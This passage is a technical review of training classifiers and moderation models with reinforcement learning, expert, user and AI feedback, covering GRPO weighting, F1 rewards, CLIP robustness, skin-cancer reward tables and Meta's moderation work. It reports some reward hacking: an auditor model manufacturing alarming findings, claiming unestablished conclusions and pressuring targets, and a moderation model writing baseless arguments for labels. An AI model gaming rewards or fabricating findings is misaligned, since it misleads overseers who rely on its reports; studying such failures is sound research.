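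The penalties in their table are also easy to misjudge. At −2 and −1, an unwelcome advert looks twice as bad as a missed one, but either error also forfeits the reward of 1 for a correct decision. The effective ratio is therefore 3 to 2, so showing an advert has the higher expected reward when the chance that it is appropriate exceeds 60 per cent. With a ratio of 2 to 1, that threshold would be 67 per cent.

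With a correctness reward, subtracting only the mean makes learning slow again on posts the model usually gets wrong. A team can keep GRPO's faster rate by normalising first and then multiplying the advantages by w. But when the reward is a proper score on a written probability, the team must remove the division by the standard deviation.

Weights set by the true label also don't distinguish between different wrong labels. Mistaking a threat for spam may be much worse than mistaking it for harassment, but a single weight for all threats treats both errors the same. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) treats class weighting as a special case of training on a full table of misclassification costs. Such a table is a natural choice of reward. If a group of rollouts for a threat includes all three labels, GRPO keeps the relative costs of the two errors and loses only their overall scale. If every wrong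 rollout makes the same mistake, the cost cancels as before.

### Rare classes

The cancellation does most harm when one label is rare. Suppose 2 per cent of posts are violations, and an untrained model answers "violating" on 2 per cent of rollouts regardless of the post. A group of eight rollouts contains at least one such answer 15 per cent of the time. A lone "violating" answer gets an advantage of +2.65 on a violating post and −2.65 on a harmless one, and harmless posts are 49 times as common. The model therefore learns to answer "allowed" for every post unless it quickly finds features that separate the two kinds.

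As the model's probability of answering "violating" falls, the signal it needs to learn that answer disappears. At a probability of 0.001, fewer than 1 per cent of groups on violating posts contain a correct answer. The standard way to restore the balance is to give those posts a weight of 49, but GRPO cancels the weight.

Resampling avoids this problem without changing the algorithm. The trainer shows the model each violating post 49 times as often, which on average has the same effect as multiplying the post's advantages by 49 after normalising. Resampling takes more rollouts than multiplying, but each repetition draws fresh ones and gives the model another chance to find the right answer. Multiplying is noisier because one lucky guess can produce a very large update.

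The choice of statistic for normalising also affects whether the weights cancel. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization* replaces the standard deviation of the current group with a running estimate for each set of users who share preferences. Keeping a separate estimate for each true label would cancel the weights again, because each estimate would grow with its label's weight. A single estimate shared by all posts would preserve them.

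Any of these corrections changes what the model's probabilities mean. A calibrated model trained on equal numbers of violating and harmless posts gives 0.5 to a post that, on the platform, has a 2 per cent chance of being a violation. To recover the real probability, the platform must divide the model's odds by 49.

If a model's probabilities are accurate, training may not need to include error costs. The platform can change its threshold instead. For example, it can lower the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 if it decides that a missed violation is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal rather than four times. A model trained on a cost-weighted correctness reward would need retraining.

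### F1 as a reward

Teams that work with rare classes often judge a classifier by its F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of violations caught, FP the number of harmless posts flagged, and FN the number of violations missed. As with precision and recall, no fixed per-post reward adds up to F1, because each decision's effect on F1 depends on all the others.

| Caught, missed, wrongly flagged | F1 | Effect of catching one more | Effect of one more wrongful flag |
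|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50 | 0.50 | +0.0075 | −0.0025 |
| 90, 10, 10 | 0.90 | +0.0055 | −0.0045 |

One more correct flag offsets three wrongful flags for the weaker classifier but only 1.2 for the stronger one, so no fixed pair of rewards can represent both. For a large dataset, the ratio of the F1 gain from a correct flag to the F1 loss from a wrongful one is (2 − F) to F, where F is the current F1 score. If a flag has probability p of being correct, it raises expected F1 when p(2 − F) exceeds (1 − p)F, which simplifies to p > F/2.

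*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that the best threshold for calibrated probabilities is half the best achievable F1. The threshold is therefore never above 0.5, and it depends on the other cases in the batch. In the paper's example, a case with a probability of 0.1 should count as positive if it is the likeliest in its batch. In a batch with many cases at 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the same case should count as negative.

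A trainer can still use F1 in a policy gradient in two ways. The first is to compute it for a whole batch and give every decision the same reward, but then most of the signal on any one post comes from the other posts. If 2 per cent of posts were violations, 27 per cent of 64-post batches would contain none, and no decision in those batches could earn an F1 above zero. The second is to reward each caught violation with 2 − F, subtract F for each wrongful flag, and update F as training proceeds. But those amounts depend on the post's true label, so GRPO's division would cancel them.

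F1 also rewards the wrong behaviour in a model that has learned nothing. Lipton and colleagues prove that a classifier unable to tell cases apart maximises expected F1 by labelling every case positive. If 2 per cent of cases are violations, flagging everything scores about 0.04, while flagging nothing scores 0. A platform that added a rare rule category and trained on F1 from the start would therefore reward the model for removing everything. Lipton and colleagues warn of a similar danger in tagging medical articles with 26,853 subject terms, where averaging F1 over the terms rewards a model for frequently assigning rare terms it can't recognise.

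Tuning a threshold is much simpler. The platform trains the model with a proper scoring rule, scores a labelled validation set, and tries every possible cut-off. It doesn't need rollouts, and if the metric changes later, it only has to repeat the search. The scores don't strictly need to be calibrated, as long as they rank posts sensibly. A policy gradient could still do better if it improved the ranking, for instance by leading the model to reason more carefully about borderline posts.

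The reliability of a tuned threshold depends on the data used to choose it. With 7,505 validation examples, Yoon and colleagues found that tuning raised F1 from 0.226 to 0.246 for 30-day deaths and from 0.322 to 0.361 for 90-day deaths. On the claims task they had only 316, and tuning lowered F1 slightly, from 0.860 to 0.853. For a very rare rule category, the number of violations in the validation set may limit the result more than the choice of training method.

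## Studies that train classifiers on expert, user and AI feedback

A recorded label gives the right class for an input, but not how clear the case is, how serious a mistake would be or which wrong class is easiest to mistake for the right one. People can judge these things separately. They can also judge a classifier's decisions after it makes them, which is often the only feedback a deployed system gets.

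### Which of two texts fits a label better

*Prefer to Classify* (Kim, Shin and Kang, 2023) trained text classifiers on ordinary labels and on comparisons that record which of two texts fits the same label better. For example, two restaurant reviews may both be positive, and the comparison shows which one is more positive. This adds information that the labels don't contain, whereas choosing the better of two labels for a single text is just another way of labelling it.

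They gave RoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, two kinds of output layer. One predicts the label in the usual way. The other gives text x a score h(x, y) for how well it fits label y, and learns from the comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a fits y better than b) = σ(h(a, y) − h(b, y))

The training loss has four parts:

total loss = cross-entropy on the labels + Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons + λ₁ · consistency loss + λ₂ · diversity loss

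If a is the preferred text, the consistency loss is max(0, p(y | b) − p(y | a)), where p is the classifier's probability. It is positive only when the classifier is more confident about b than about a. The printed formula reverses the two probabilities, which would penalise the order that Kim and colleagues want. The diversity loss discourages three copies of the scoring layer from becoming identical.

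An RLHF reward model uses the same formula to compare two outputs for one input, so its scores can rank the labels for a post but can't rank posts against each other. Kim and colleagues' scoring layer compares two inputs for one label, so it can rank posts by how clearly they break a rule. It can't choose between labels, because adding a constant to every score for one label changes none of the comparisons. No policy learns to maximise the layer's scores. The comparisons influence the classifier only through the consistency loss and the layers that the classification and scoring outputs share.

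Kim and colleagues got comparisons from three sources. GPT-3 compared 5,000 pairs of texts for $8. Crowd workers compared another 5,000 pairs at $1.60 for ten, a hundred times GPT-3's price. The third source was free and relied on how many annotators had chosen each label. If nine of ten annotators called one text positive and only six of ten called another positive, the first counted as the better fit for that label.

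GPT-3's comparisons reduced test error by an average of 11.6 per cent on four datasets, relative to ordinary training. On the Emotion tweets, balanced accuracy rose from 88.6 to 90.7 per cent. GPT-3 scored only 50.2 per cent when it labelled the tweets itself, so the classifier wasn't just copying GPT-3's labels. On six other datasets, comparisons from annotators' votes gave an average accuracy of 79.6 per cent, against 78.1 for ordinary training and 78.7 for soft labels made from the same votes. As the comparisons and soft labels contained the same information, the 0.9-point difference between them must come from how the loss uses it.

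The most useful experiment added 5,000 items of each kind to the same 7,500 labelled texts. "Hard" texts are the ones annotators disagreed on more.

| Training data | Accuracy (%) | Hard texts (%) | Easy texts (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 labels | 69.0 | 59.3 | 80.0 | 9.3 |
| plus 5,000 newly labelled texts | 71.2 | 57.9 | 84.2 | 9.2 |
| plus 5,000 comparisons by GPT-3 | 71.5 | 61.8 | 82.3 | 6.6 |
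| plus 5,000 comparisons from votes | 71.4 | 61.2 | 83.1 | 6.8 |
| plus 5,000 comparisons by crowd workers | 71.7 | 62.1 | 83.0 | 6.1 |

Overall accuracy varies less across the last four rows than between runs. The comparisons had a clearer effect on hard texts and on calibration, which is useful for a platform that sets a threshold on borderline posts. However, none of the baselines rescaled the probabilities after training, which is the easiest way to improve calibration.

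In the ablation study, the Bradley-Terry loss alone, with a single scoring layer, raised accuracy by only 0.6 points on one dataset and 0.02 on another. Adding the consistency loss later raised accuracy by 0.6 and 1.0 points. A team could therefore try the consistency loss first, since it acts directly on the classifier's probabilities and needs no scoring layer. Current language models would both compare and label texts better than GPT-3 did, so the relative value of comparisons may have changed since 2023.

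### Pairs that name a particular mistake

CLIP, an image-text model, classifies a picture by matching it to captions. It is known to be misled by writing in the picture, and may label a photograph of a dog as a cat if someone writes "cat" on it. *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization* (Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues, 2024) makes a preference pair from each doctored image, with the caption for the real object preferred and the caption for the written word rejected.

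One study treated CLIP as a one-step policy that chooses among K captions, and trained it with DPO, IPO or KTO. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) only needs each output to be labelled good or bad. The study also added a KL penalty on clean images to keep CLIP's predictions for them close to those of the original model.

With the caption network frozen, the quantity inside the DPO and IPO losses simplifies to

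h = (I(x) − I₀(x)) · (T(right) − T(wrong)) / τ

I(x) and I₀(x) are the new and original vectors for the image, T gives the vector for a caption, and τ is a constant. Training therefore moves the image's vector away from the caption for the written word and towards the caption for the object. The vectors for other captions don't change, so the classifier still works with labels that weren't used in this training.

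Afzali and colleagues trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on eight other datasets, adding misleading words to the images by computer.

| Method | Accuracy on images with misleading words (%) |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 31.3 |
| PAINT, the best earlier defence | 46.3 |
| DPO | 49.0 |
| IPO | 51.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 |

Nearly half of KTO's lead over PAINT comes from one dataset, the EuroSAT satellite images. On clean images, KTO was 0.8 points worse than the best earlier defence. On three collections of real photographs with misleading text, the new methods averaged 65.4 to 67.5 per cent, only slightly above the 64.5 per cent of Defense-Prefix, an earlier defence.

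Afzali and colleagues built the pairs in this experiment from the true labels and the words they had added, so no person expressed a preference. Each pair identifies one wrong label, but this is usually the wrong label to which the classifier already gives the most probability. Suppose CLIP gives the doctored photograph a probability of 0.20 for "dog", 0.75 for "cat" and 0.05 for everything else. Cross-entropy raises the score for "dog" at a rate of 0.80 and lowers the score for "cat" at a rate of 0.75, which is almost the same direction as the update from the pair.

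The remaining difference is how much training changes the model. Afzali and colleagues found that CLIP's predictions on clean images changed less with their methods than with cross-entropy. Their accuracy tables compare the methods with earlier defences but not with cross-entropy plus the same KL penalty, so it is unclear how much the preference losses contribute. A stronger penalty helped preserve accuracy on unfamiliar clean images but reduced robustness to misleading words, and IPO was very sensitive to β.

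In a second experiment, they used deliberately false preferences, such as preferring the caption "The woman is working" for a picture of a man working. They trained only a matrix W placed after CLIP's networks, which they could apply at partial strength by raising its singular values to a power t. At t = 0, CLIP behaves normally, and at t = 1 it reverses the genders. At a point in between, it favours neither gender but still recognises the activity. For the caption "an image of a police", the original model retrieved two women and eight men, and the adjusted one retrieved five of each. One query with ten images is only an illustration, but the method lets a team adjust the strength of the change after training.

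Some later work on CLIP used policy gradients instead of preference losses. For example, experiments in 2026 used GRPO to adapt CLIP at test time.

### Expert tables of rewards and penalties

Doctors have a strong reason to weigh some mistakes more heavily than others, since overlooking a melanoma is far more dangerous than removing a harmless mole. *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2023) uses a table of rewards that three dermatologists agreed on. The table has a row for each of seven true diagnoses and a column for each possible prediction, and each cell holds the reward or penalty for that combination. The values depend on the type of cancer, and missing a melanoma should carry the largest penalty.

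Barata and colleagues began with an image network trained on 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, using cross-entropy weighted by class frequency. They then trained a small second network by deep Q-learning, a method that learns to predict the reward of each possible action. The second network took the first network's internal features and scores for the seven diagnoses as inputs, and chose the diagnosis with the highest predicted reward. The reward table takes the place of a learned reward model, and the method uses no preference pairs or policy gradient.

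On 1,511 test images, the system found 136 of 171 melanomas instead of 105, which raised sensitivity (recall for one diagnosis) from 61.4 to 79.5 per cent. For basal cell carcinoma, a more common and less deadly cancer, it found 81 of 93 instead of 74, which raised sensitivity from about 79.5 to 87.1 per cent. The first network had classified most of the extra melanomas as moles.

The system correctly diagnosed 38 more of these cancers, but its total errors rose from 298 to 333, so it must have made 73 more errors on the other five conditions. The table is meant to trade errors in this way. The average accuracy that Barata and colleagues report still rose from 77.8 to 79.2 per cent, evidently because it gives each diagnosis equal weight.

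They also report that the second network was less overconfident, citing a rise in the median entropy of its predictions from 0.30 to 1.46 bits. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities, not whether they match observed frequencies. In addition, a Q-network outputs predicted rewards, and converting these to probabilities doesn't make them calibrated.

In an online study, 89 dermatologists diagnosed images first without help and then with predictions from one of the two models. They were correct 68.0 per cent of the time without help, 75.3 per cent with the supervised model and 79.9 per cent with the reward-trained one. Their sensitivity for melanoma was 62.4, 69.4 and 83.9 per cent respectively.

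Such a table can also be used without reinforcement learning. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the system can calculate a decision's expected reward by multiplying the probability of each possible diagnosis by the reward in its row and adding the results. It can then choose the decision with the highest expected reward. With two diagnoses, this is the same threshold rule as in the moderation example. If missing a melanoma is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a melanoma probability of 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Barata and colleagues give no such baseline for the seven-way diagnosis, so the rise in melanoma sensitivity doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary.

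Thresholds were tested on treatment decisions. Ten experts supplied both the thresholds and the reward tables for three situations. The unadjusted model acted on its most likely class.

| Situation and measure | Unadjusted | Thresholds | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss or remove: malignant lesions removed | 78.2% | 88.9% | 88.0% |
| Local treatment also possible: malignant lesions mismanaged | 21.8% | 5.2% | 13.4% |
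| Patients with many moles: melanomas removed, of 55 | 5 | 14 | 34 |
| Patients with many moles: patients who lose more than three benign lesions, of 524 | 2 | 13 | 23 |

In the first situation, thresholds and rewards did not differ significantly in the number of melanomas removed. Thresholds did better in the second, but this measure ignores harmless lesions, so it favours whichever rule removes more lesions.

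Rewards did much better in the third situation. Lowering the thresholds to the strictest expert's values caught 27 melanomas, still fewer than 34, and 98 patients lost more than three benign lesions. The reward-trained model could also assign doubtful lesions to monitoring, and did so for 11 more melanomas and 3,045 benign lesions. But the comparison favoured the reward-trained model, which learned from other patients in the same collection and received each lesion's features relative to the patient's average. The thresholds were applied to the original network, which had neither advantage. A fair test would train an ordinary classifier on the same patients with the same inputs and then apply thresholds.

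Barata and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds need no retraining when preferences change. Teams have kept using reward tables, as in Microsoft's 2026 model for placing adverts, but those that switch from Q-learning to GRPO need to stop GRPO's normalisation from cancelling the cost weights.

### Learning from decisions already made

Experts can describe mistakes in a table before they happen, while a deployed system collects feedback on the decisions it has made, such as clicks on an advert or the results of appeals. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) presents a method for learning from logs of this feedback, which don't show how a different decision would have turned out.

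The main tool is inverse-propensity weighting, the correction for logged decisions from the theory section. If π₀(y | x) is the old system's probability of choosing decision y (the propensity), the estimated reward of a new policy π is the average over the log of

r · π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

Suppose a platform has 1,000 similar posts, 70 per cent of which are violations. The old classifier labels one in ten "violating" at random and the rest "allowed", and reviewers check every decision.

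| Old decision | Times chosen | Correct | Weight 1/π₀ | Weighted correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 100 | 70 | 10 | 700 |
| Allowed | 900 | 270 | 1.11 | 300 |

Among the correct decisions, "allowed" appears almost four times as often as "violating", so a classifier trained only to imitate them would learn the wrong answer. Dividing the last column by 1,000 gives the right estimates, with "violating" correct 70 per cent of the time if it were always the answer, and "allowed" 30 per cent.

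The calculation fails if reviewers never see the posts that the classifier allowed. Suppose the platform flags every post that scores above 0.8 and reviews only those. A post that scores 0.3 is never flagged, so the log contains no flagged posts like it to give extra weight, and no verdicts on the decision to allow such posts. If a new kind of abuse always scores 0.3, the log looks the same as if that abuse did not exist. Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, state the formal condition that the old system must have had a nonzero chance of choosing every action on every input.

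A platform can estimate how many violations it missed by sending a random sample of allowed posts to reviewers. If it reviews 1 per cent of 100,000 allowed posts and finds five violations, each counts as 100, for an estimate of 500 missed violations. The standard error is about 220, so small samples give only rough estimates. With two labels, each review also reveals the correct label, so the platform can train the classifier using ordinary cross-entropy with these weights. Appeals are harder to correct for, because authors decide whether to appeal and the platform doesn't know how likely they are to do so.

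Even with a suitable log, a flexible network can get a low estimated loss without learning to classify well. Joachims and colleagues give a correct decision a loss of 0 and a wrong one a loss of 1. Correct decisions then add nothing to the estimate, so a network can reach a perfect estimated loss just by avoiding the wrong decisions in the log. They call this propensity overfitting and counter it by subtracting a constant λ from every loss. With λ = 0.9, a correct decision has a loss of −0.9 and a wrong one +0.1, so the network learns mainly from the correct decisions.

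To choose λ, they train with nine values and compare the results using a second estimate, which divides the weighted loss by the average of π/π₀. This average should be close to 1. If it is far below 1, the new network is assigning low probability to the logged decisions whether or not they were right.

They tested the method on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using a log of decisions by a simple policy that was wrong 49 per cent of the time. With λ = 0, the new network was worse than that policy. With a well-chosen λ, its error fell from 13 to 8.2 per cent as the log grew from 50,000 to 250,000 decisions. This roughly matched the error of the same network trained with cross-entropy on 50,000 full labels, so about five right-or-wrong verdicts could replace one label. Values of λ between 0.8 and 1 worked well, whereas the baseline that policy-gradient methods normally use, the policy's average loss,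 would have been about 0.1.

Osband's 2026 experiment on old guesses also favoured learning mainly from successes.

### Users who say whether an answer is right

Gao, Choi and Artzi (2022), in *Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering*, studied verdicts on a task with many more options. Given a question and a passage, the model selects the stretch of the passage that answers the question. An 800-token passage has about 320,000 possible stretches. The user's verdict gives a reward of 1 for the correct stretch and −0.1 for any other, much like Joachims and colleagues' losses with λ = 0.9. Gao and colleagues simulated the users from recorded answers.

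The model first learned from a few fully labelled questions. It then answered a stream of new ones, either updating after each small batch of verdicts ("live") or collecting all the verdicts first and training on the log. The F1 scores below measure the overlap between the words the model chose and the correct ones.

| Dataset | 64 labels | After live feedback | 1,024 labels | After live feedback | After training on the log | All labels |
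|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 18.0 | 81.6 | 78.0 | 85.2 | 86.5 | 92.3 |
| HotpotQA | 24.8 | 67.5 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 73.2 | 80.0 |
| Natural Questions | 21.8 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 67.9 | 71.8 | 81.2 |
| NewsQA | 20.6 | 1.1 | 55.1 | 56.3 | 55.7 | 71.0 |
| TriviaQA | 16.2 | 17.5 | 34.2 | 62.1 | 7.5 | 78.6 |
| SearchQA | 34.4 | 3.1 | 65.0 | 70.3 | 4.1 | 83.8 |

On the first three datasets, verdicts turned a very weak model into a useful one, though never as good as one trained on all the labels. On the others, feedback sometimes made the model's score collapse. Training on the log cut a model's score on SearchQA from 65.0 to 4.1, the most worrying result for a platform. Gao, Choi and Artzi suspect that poor reference answers caused the failures, since the creators of TriviaQA and SearchQA matched questions to web pages automatically. When they flipped 8 per cent of the verdicts at random on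 datasets where learning worked, the final scores hardly changed. Flipping 20 per cent could make learning fail if the model had started with only 64 labels.

Their model always gave its most probable answer. This scored 80.0 on SQuAD, compared with 73.6 when it sampled answers from its probabilities, and it meant users weren't deliberately shown less probable answers. But the resulting log doesn't meet the condition for inverse-propensity weighting, because the model had no chance of choosing any other answer. When training on the log, the team multiplied each reward by the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, capped at 1, which can't correct for answers the model never gave.

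Feedback also helped models adapt to new kinds of questions without any new labels. Scores rose by more than two points in 22 of 30 pairings of original and new datasets. With feedback, a model first trained on SearchQA rose from 45 to 84 on SQuAD, but one first trained on SQuAD fell from 23.5 to 4.2 on SearchQA.

Real users had already taken part in a few such studies. In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback* (2018), a system that turns questions about maps into database queries learned from both logged human feedback and simulated feedback. One correction was to search for florists under "shop: florist" instead of under retail land. *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) followed up the simulations with thousands of interactions in which people asked their own questions and judged the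 answers. The models improved over time, including on new kinds of question. In one experiment, the researchers collected only 200 examples in each of nine rounds, so gathering useful feedback need not require the traffic of a large platform.

### Verdicts from another AI model

User verdicts can be sparse or wrong, but users have little reason to prefer an answer just because it sounds alarming, whereas an AI judge may reward it for that. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, met this problem at Anthropic when they trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. The auditor produces an investigation over many turns, not a label. It is closer to a reasoning classifier than to a direct one, because it can vary the evidence it presents as well as its conclusion.

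Rosu and Wang first tried two rewards that scored one investigation at a time. The first was higher when the findings were more concerning, and the second was a yes-or-no reward on target models with a hidden behaviour planted in their instructions. The auditor learned to exploit both by manufacturing alarming findings or describing conclusions it had not established. It drifted towards pressuring targets into confessions with the first reward and became aggressive and manipulative with the second.

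They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. This reward was harder to exploit, plausibly because the judge can check one account against the other, which makes an invented finding easier to spot. The best auditor ran controlled experiments, changing the framing of a question and treating the target's answers as data.

| | Trained Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, a larger model |
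|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism | 14.0 | 13.1 |

Training raised realism from 4.6, although the reward did not target it separately. The auditor also worked on harder targets whose hidden behaviour came from fine-tuning instead of instructions.

Comparisons alone did not keep false positives low. Rosu and Wang also had to include targets with nothing planted, which made up half of each batch in the best run. The auditor's score for avoiding false positives then held at 99.6. If every target had something planted, the auditor would never be wrong to report a problem, so it would learn to always report one. A moderation model trained only on violations would learn the same habit, even if a judge compared its explanations in pairs, because it would never see a case where the right answer is to make no accusation.

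## Production moderation systems and published safety classifiers

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all used reinforcement learning to train models that judge whether real users' content breaks the rules. Company reports cover practical details that public datasets leave out, such as the price of expert labels and the compute needed to run a classifier. But outsiders can't repeat tests on private data, and companies rarely publish enough comparisons to show which part of a system produced its results.

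The most detailed of these reports is *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from Meta. It covers the case where the model has to apply a long written policy, which the experiments on public datasets didn't cover.

### Training on a few hundred expert labels

Liu and colleagues took three two-label tasks from Meta's production data and identified them only as Task 1, Task 2 and Task 3. Their sample prompt contains the policy, the content, and account details such as the biography, country and recent posts. The model reasons through the policy step by step, then writes an answer for each rule and a final verdict. The violation score is the probability of the verdict token.

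Expert labels for such tasks are slow to collect. Policy writers first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. Expert reviewers then train for about two months before producing a few hundred labels a week, and many of those labels need several rounds of correction. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

The team trained with GRPO and set β to 0, which removes the KL penalty, because they found the models consistently did better without it. Their main measure is recall at 90 per cent precision, the share of violations a classifier catches at a threshold where nine flags in ten are correct.

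They used reinforcement learning alone to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on 661 examples for Task 1 and 200 for Task 3. It often matched or beat the same model after SFT on tens of thousands of examples. Adding reinforcement learning with GRPO after SFT on a few thousand examples typically raised recall at 90 per cent precision by 5 to 15 points. The gain was smaller after SFT on tens of thousands. The team attributes this to heavy SFT tying the model to the patterns it has learned, which leaves GRPO few alternatives to explore.

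These results contrast with those on public datasets of short texts, where SFT beat GRPO every time. The written policy may explain the difference. A model that has the policy in its prompt may need only a few hundred examples to correct how it interprets the policy, whereas emotion labels on tweets depend more on annotators' habits.

Label quality may also explain some of reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT. The team used high-quality examples for reinforcement learning, sampled in the same way as the ground-truth set. Liu and colleagues don't say that the tens of thousands of SFT examples met the same standard. If those labels came from less expert reviewers, or from a different mix of posts, SFT was at a disadvantage unrelated to its loss function. The fairest comparison would be to run SFT on the same 661 examples.

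Reinforcement learning needs fewer labels but more compute. Accuracy rose sharply when the training budget reached 2.4 billion tokens and levelled off from 4.8 billion. The faster of two software frameworks processed about 4,600 tokens per second on each GPU for Task 2. At that speed, 2.4 billion tokens take about 145 GPU-hours, compared with about 360 using the slower framework. Either is a small expense compared with months of expert labelling.

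### Explanations that shrink or fit the label

When the reward depended on the final label and not on the explanation, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. By the end it wrote little more than "true" or "false". Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, although the shorter answers earned their reward as intended, by naming the right label. Li and colleagues saw a similar shortening on image tasks, where reasoning turned out to be unnecessary.

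A platform may need the explanation anyway, to tell an author why it removed a post. The team therefore had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check whether explanations followed the instructions and kept to the facts in the policy. Factual errors became rarer during training, but mainly because the explanations got shorter, which could have happened without the model becoming more accurate. If each statement has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, an explanation with ten statements has a 65 per cent chance of containing an error, and one with two has a 19 per cent chance.

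Training the model with GRPO alone made it worse at following instructions. It produced unstructured or off-topic explanations, and sometimes invented instructions. Running SFT first kept the explanations orderly, but more of them contained false claims. Rewarded for reaching the recorded label, the model wrote plausible arguments for it that had no basis in the policy. A correctness reward can't discourage this, because it depends only on the label. Mathematics and programming offer ways to check intermediate steps, but moderation lacks such a check, which Liu and colleagues call a "safety compiler".

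### Violation scores at 0 and 1

The classifiers' scores clustered near 0 and 1, as they tend to when a model has already stated its conclusion in its reasoning. The team averaged the score over several sampled answers, which raised recall at 90 per cent precision on Task 2 by up to 0.05 compared with a single answer in which the model always chose its most probable next token.

| Sampled answers averaged | Gain in recall at 90% precision |
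|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.05 |
| 32 | 0.05 |

A single sampled answer gained 0.03 without any averaging, and eight answers did no better than one. Averaging therefore added at most about 0.02, which may be noise.

Changing the output format had a much larger effect. After its reasoning, the model writes an initial decision, answers specific questions such as whether the post contains a web address, and then writes a final decision. On Task 3, scoring with this reflection step raised recall at 90 per cent precision from 0.05 to 0.59.

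A jump this large can come from a small change in ranking. Suppose a test set contains 100 violations, and 60 of them share the highest score with eight harmless posts. Flagging all 68 gives a precision of 88 per cent, just under the requirement, and no threshold can separate them, so recall at 90 per cent precision is close to zero. If a finer score ranks two of the harmless posts lower, precision rises to 91 per cent and recall jumps to 0.60. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, is less sensitive to such ties. It rose from 0.77 to 0.89, a smaller but still substantial improvement.

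Reflection helps, which is surprising because more text before a label usually makes the label's probability more extreme. Perhaps the specific answers sometimes contradict the first decision and lower the model's confidence in the final one. The published comparison covers only Task 3, so a team should test the format on its own data, which takes little effort.

### A reward in four parts

To keep the explanations long and relevant, Liu and colleagues replaced the correctness reward with the average of four rewards:

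- **Accuracy:** whether the final label is right.
- **Format:** whether the reasoning and the answer have the required structure.
- **Length:** whether the output falls within a target range.
- **Rubric:** how well the reasoning meets a list of criteria for the task.

For the rubric, a language model reads the whole explanation and answers questions such as whether the explanation correctly compares two profile pictures. This judge serves as a reward model, but it uses written criteria rather than learned preferences. For some tasks, people answer the rubric's questions instead.

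| F1 on Task 1 (interval) | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| Accuracy, format and length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| All four | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The full reward raised F1 by 0.12 for one model and 0.13 for the other. The intervals overlap for both models, but the gains are similar, and each is about twice its standard error if the intervals are at the 95 per cent level. The gains can't come from the policy learning to score well with the judge, because F1 depends only on the labels. The evidence for each part of the reward is weaker. Adding the rubric raised F1 by only 0.06 for one model. The length reward had no effect on F1 for the other, so longer explanations don't reliably lead to better labels.

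On Task 3, the rubric raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 4 per cent. Human annotations for this task made the rubric's answers verifiable, so the model received several labels per post instead of one. An SFT model could learn from the same extra labels.

Averaging the four rewards gives the judge a lot of influence. A rollout with the wrong label and a perfect rubric score receives 0.75, the same as one with the right label and a rubric score of zero. GRPO increases this influence on easy posts. If eight rollouts all have the right label, format and length, their advantages depend only on the rubric scores. Scores of 0.6 for four of them and 0.7 for the other four become advantages of −1 and +1. This explains why, in the team's experiments, the rubric score kept rising long after accuracy had levelled off. It also means that on those posts a judge's arbitrary preferences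 would shape the model as strongly as real differences in quality. Rewarding the rubric score only when the label is right would at least prevent a rollout from being rewarded for persuasive reasoning in support of the wrong label.

The team also weights rewards by inverse frequency so that common labels don't dominate. Under GRPO, such a weight cancels out unless it changes the balance among the parts of the reward.

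### Rollouts and batch size

Training settings affected the results as much as the reward did. With 8 rollouts per post, the model scored 0.17 on Task 1, and with 64 it scored 0.65. The Task 2 score rose less, from 0.53 to 0.62. Larger groups of rollouts are more likely to contain a correct answer to a hard post, which may be why the harder task benefited more. Increasing to 128 rollouts lowered the Task 1 score to 0.55. The language model that judges the rubric also limits how many rollouts a team can run.

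The effective batch size is the number of samples the trainer processes before each update. On Task 1, it had a similar effect:

| Effective batch size | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0.18 |
| 1,024 | 0.81 |
| 2,048 | 0.85 |
| 4,096 | 0.85 |

Liu and colleagues recommend a batch size of at least 1,024. The largest batches exceed the 661 examples in the Task 1 training set, so batch size probably counts rollouts, not posts. With 16 rollouts per post, a batch of 128 would then cover only eight posts, and if violations were rare, many batches would contain none. Part of the gain from larger batches could also come from more training. If every run had the same number of updates, the run with a batch of 1,024 processed eight times as many rollouts as the run with 128.

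A small batch of rollouts can make GRPO look useless compared with SFT, even on a task where GRPO works well. Zeng and colleagues used 16 rollouts per text in the comparison where SFT did better, and Meta's model also did badly on Task 1 with 16.

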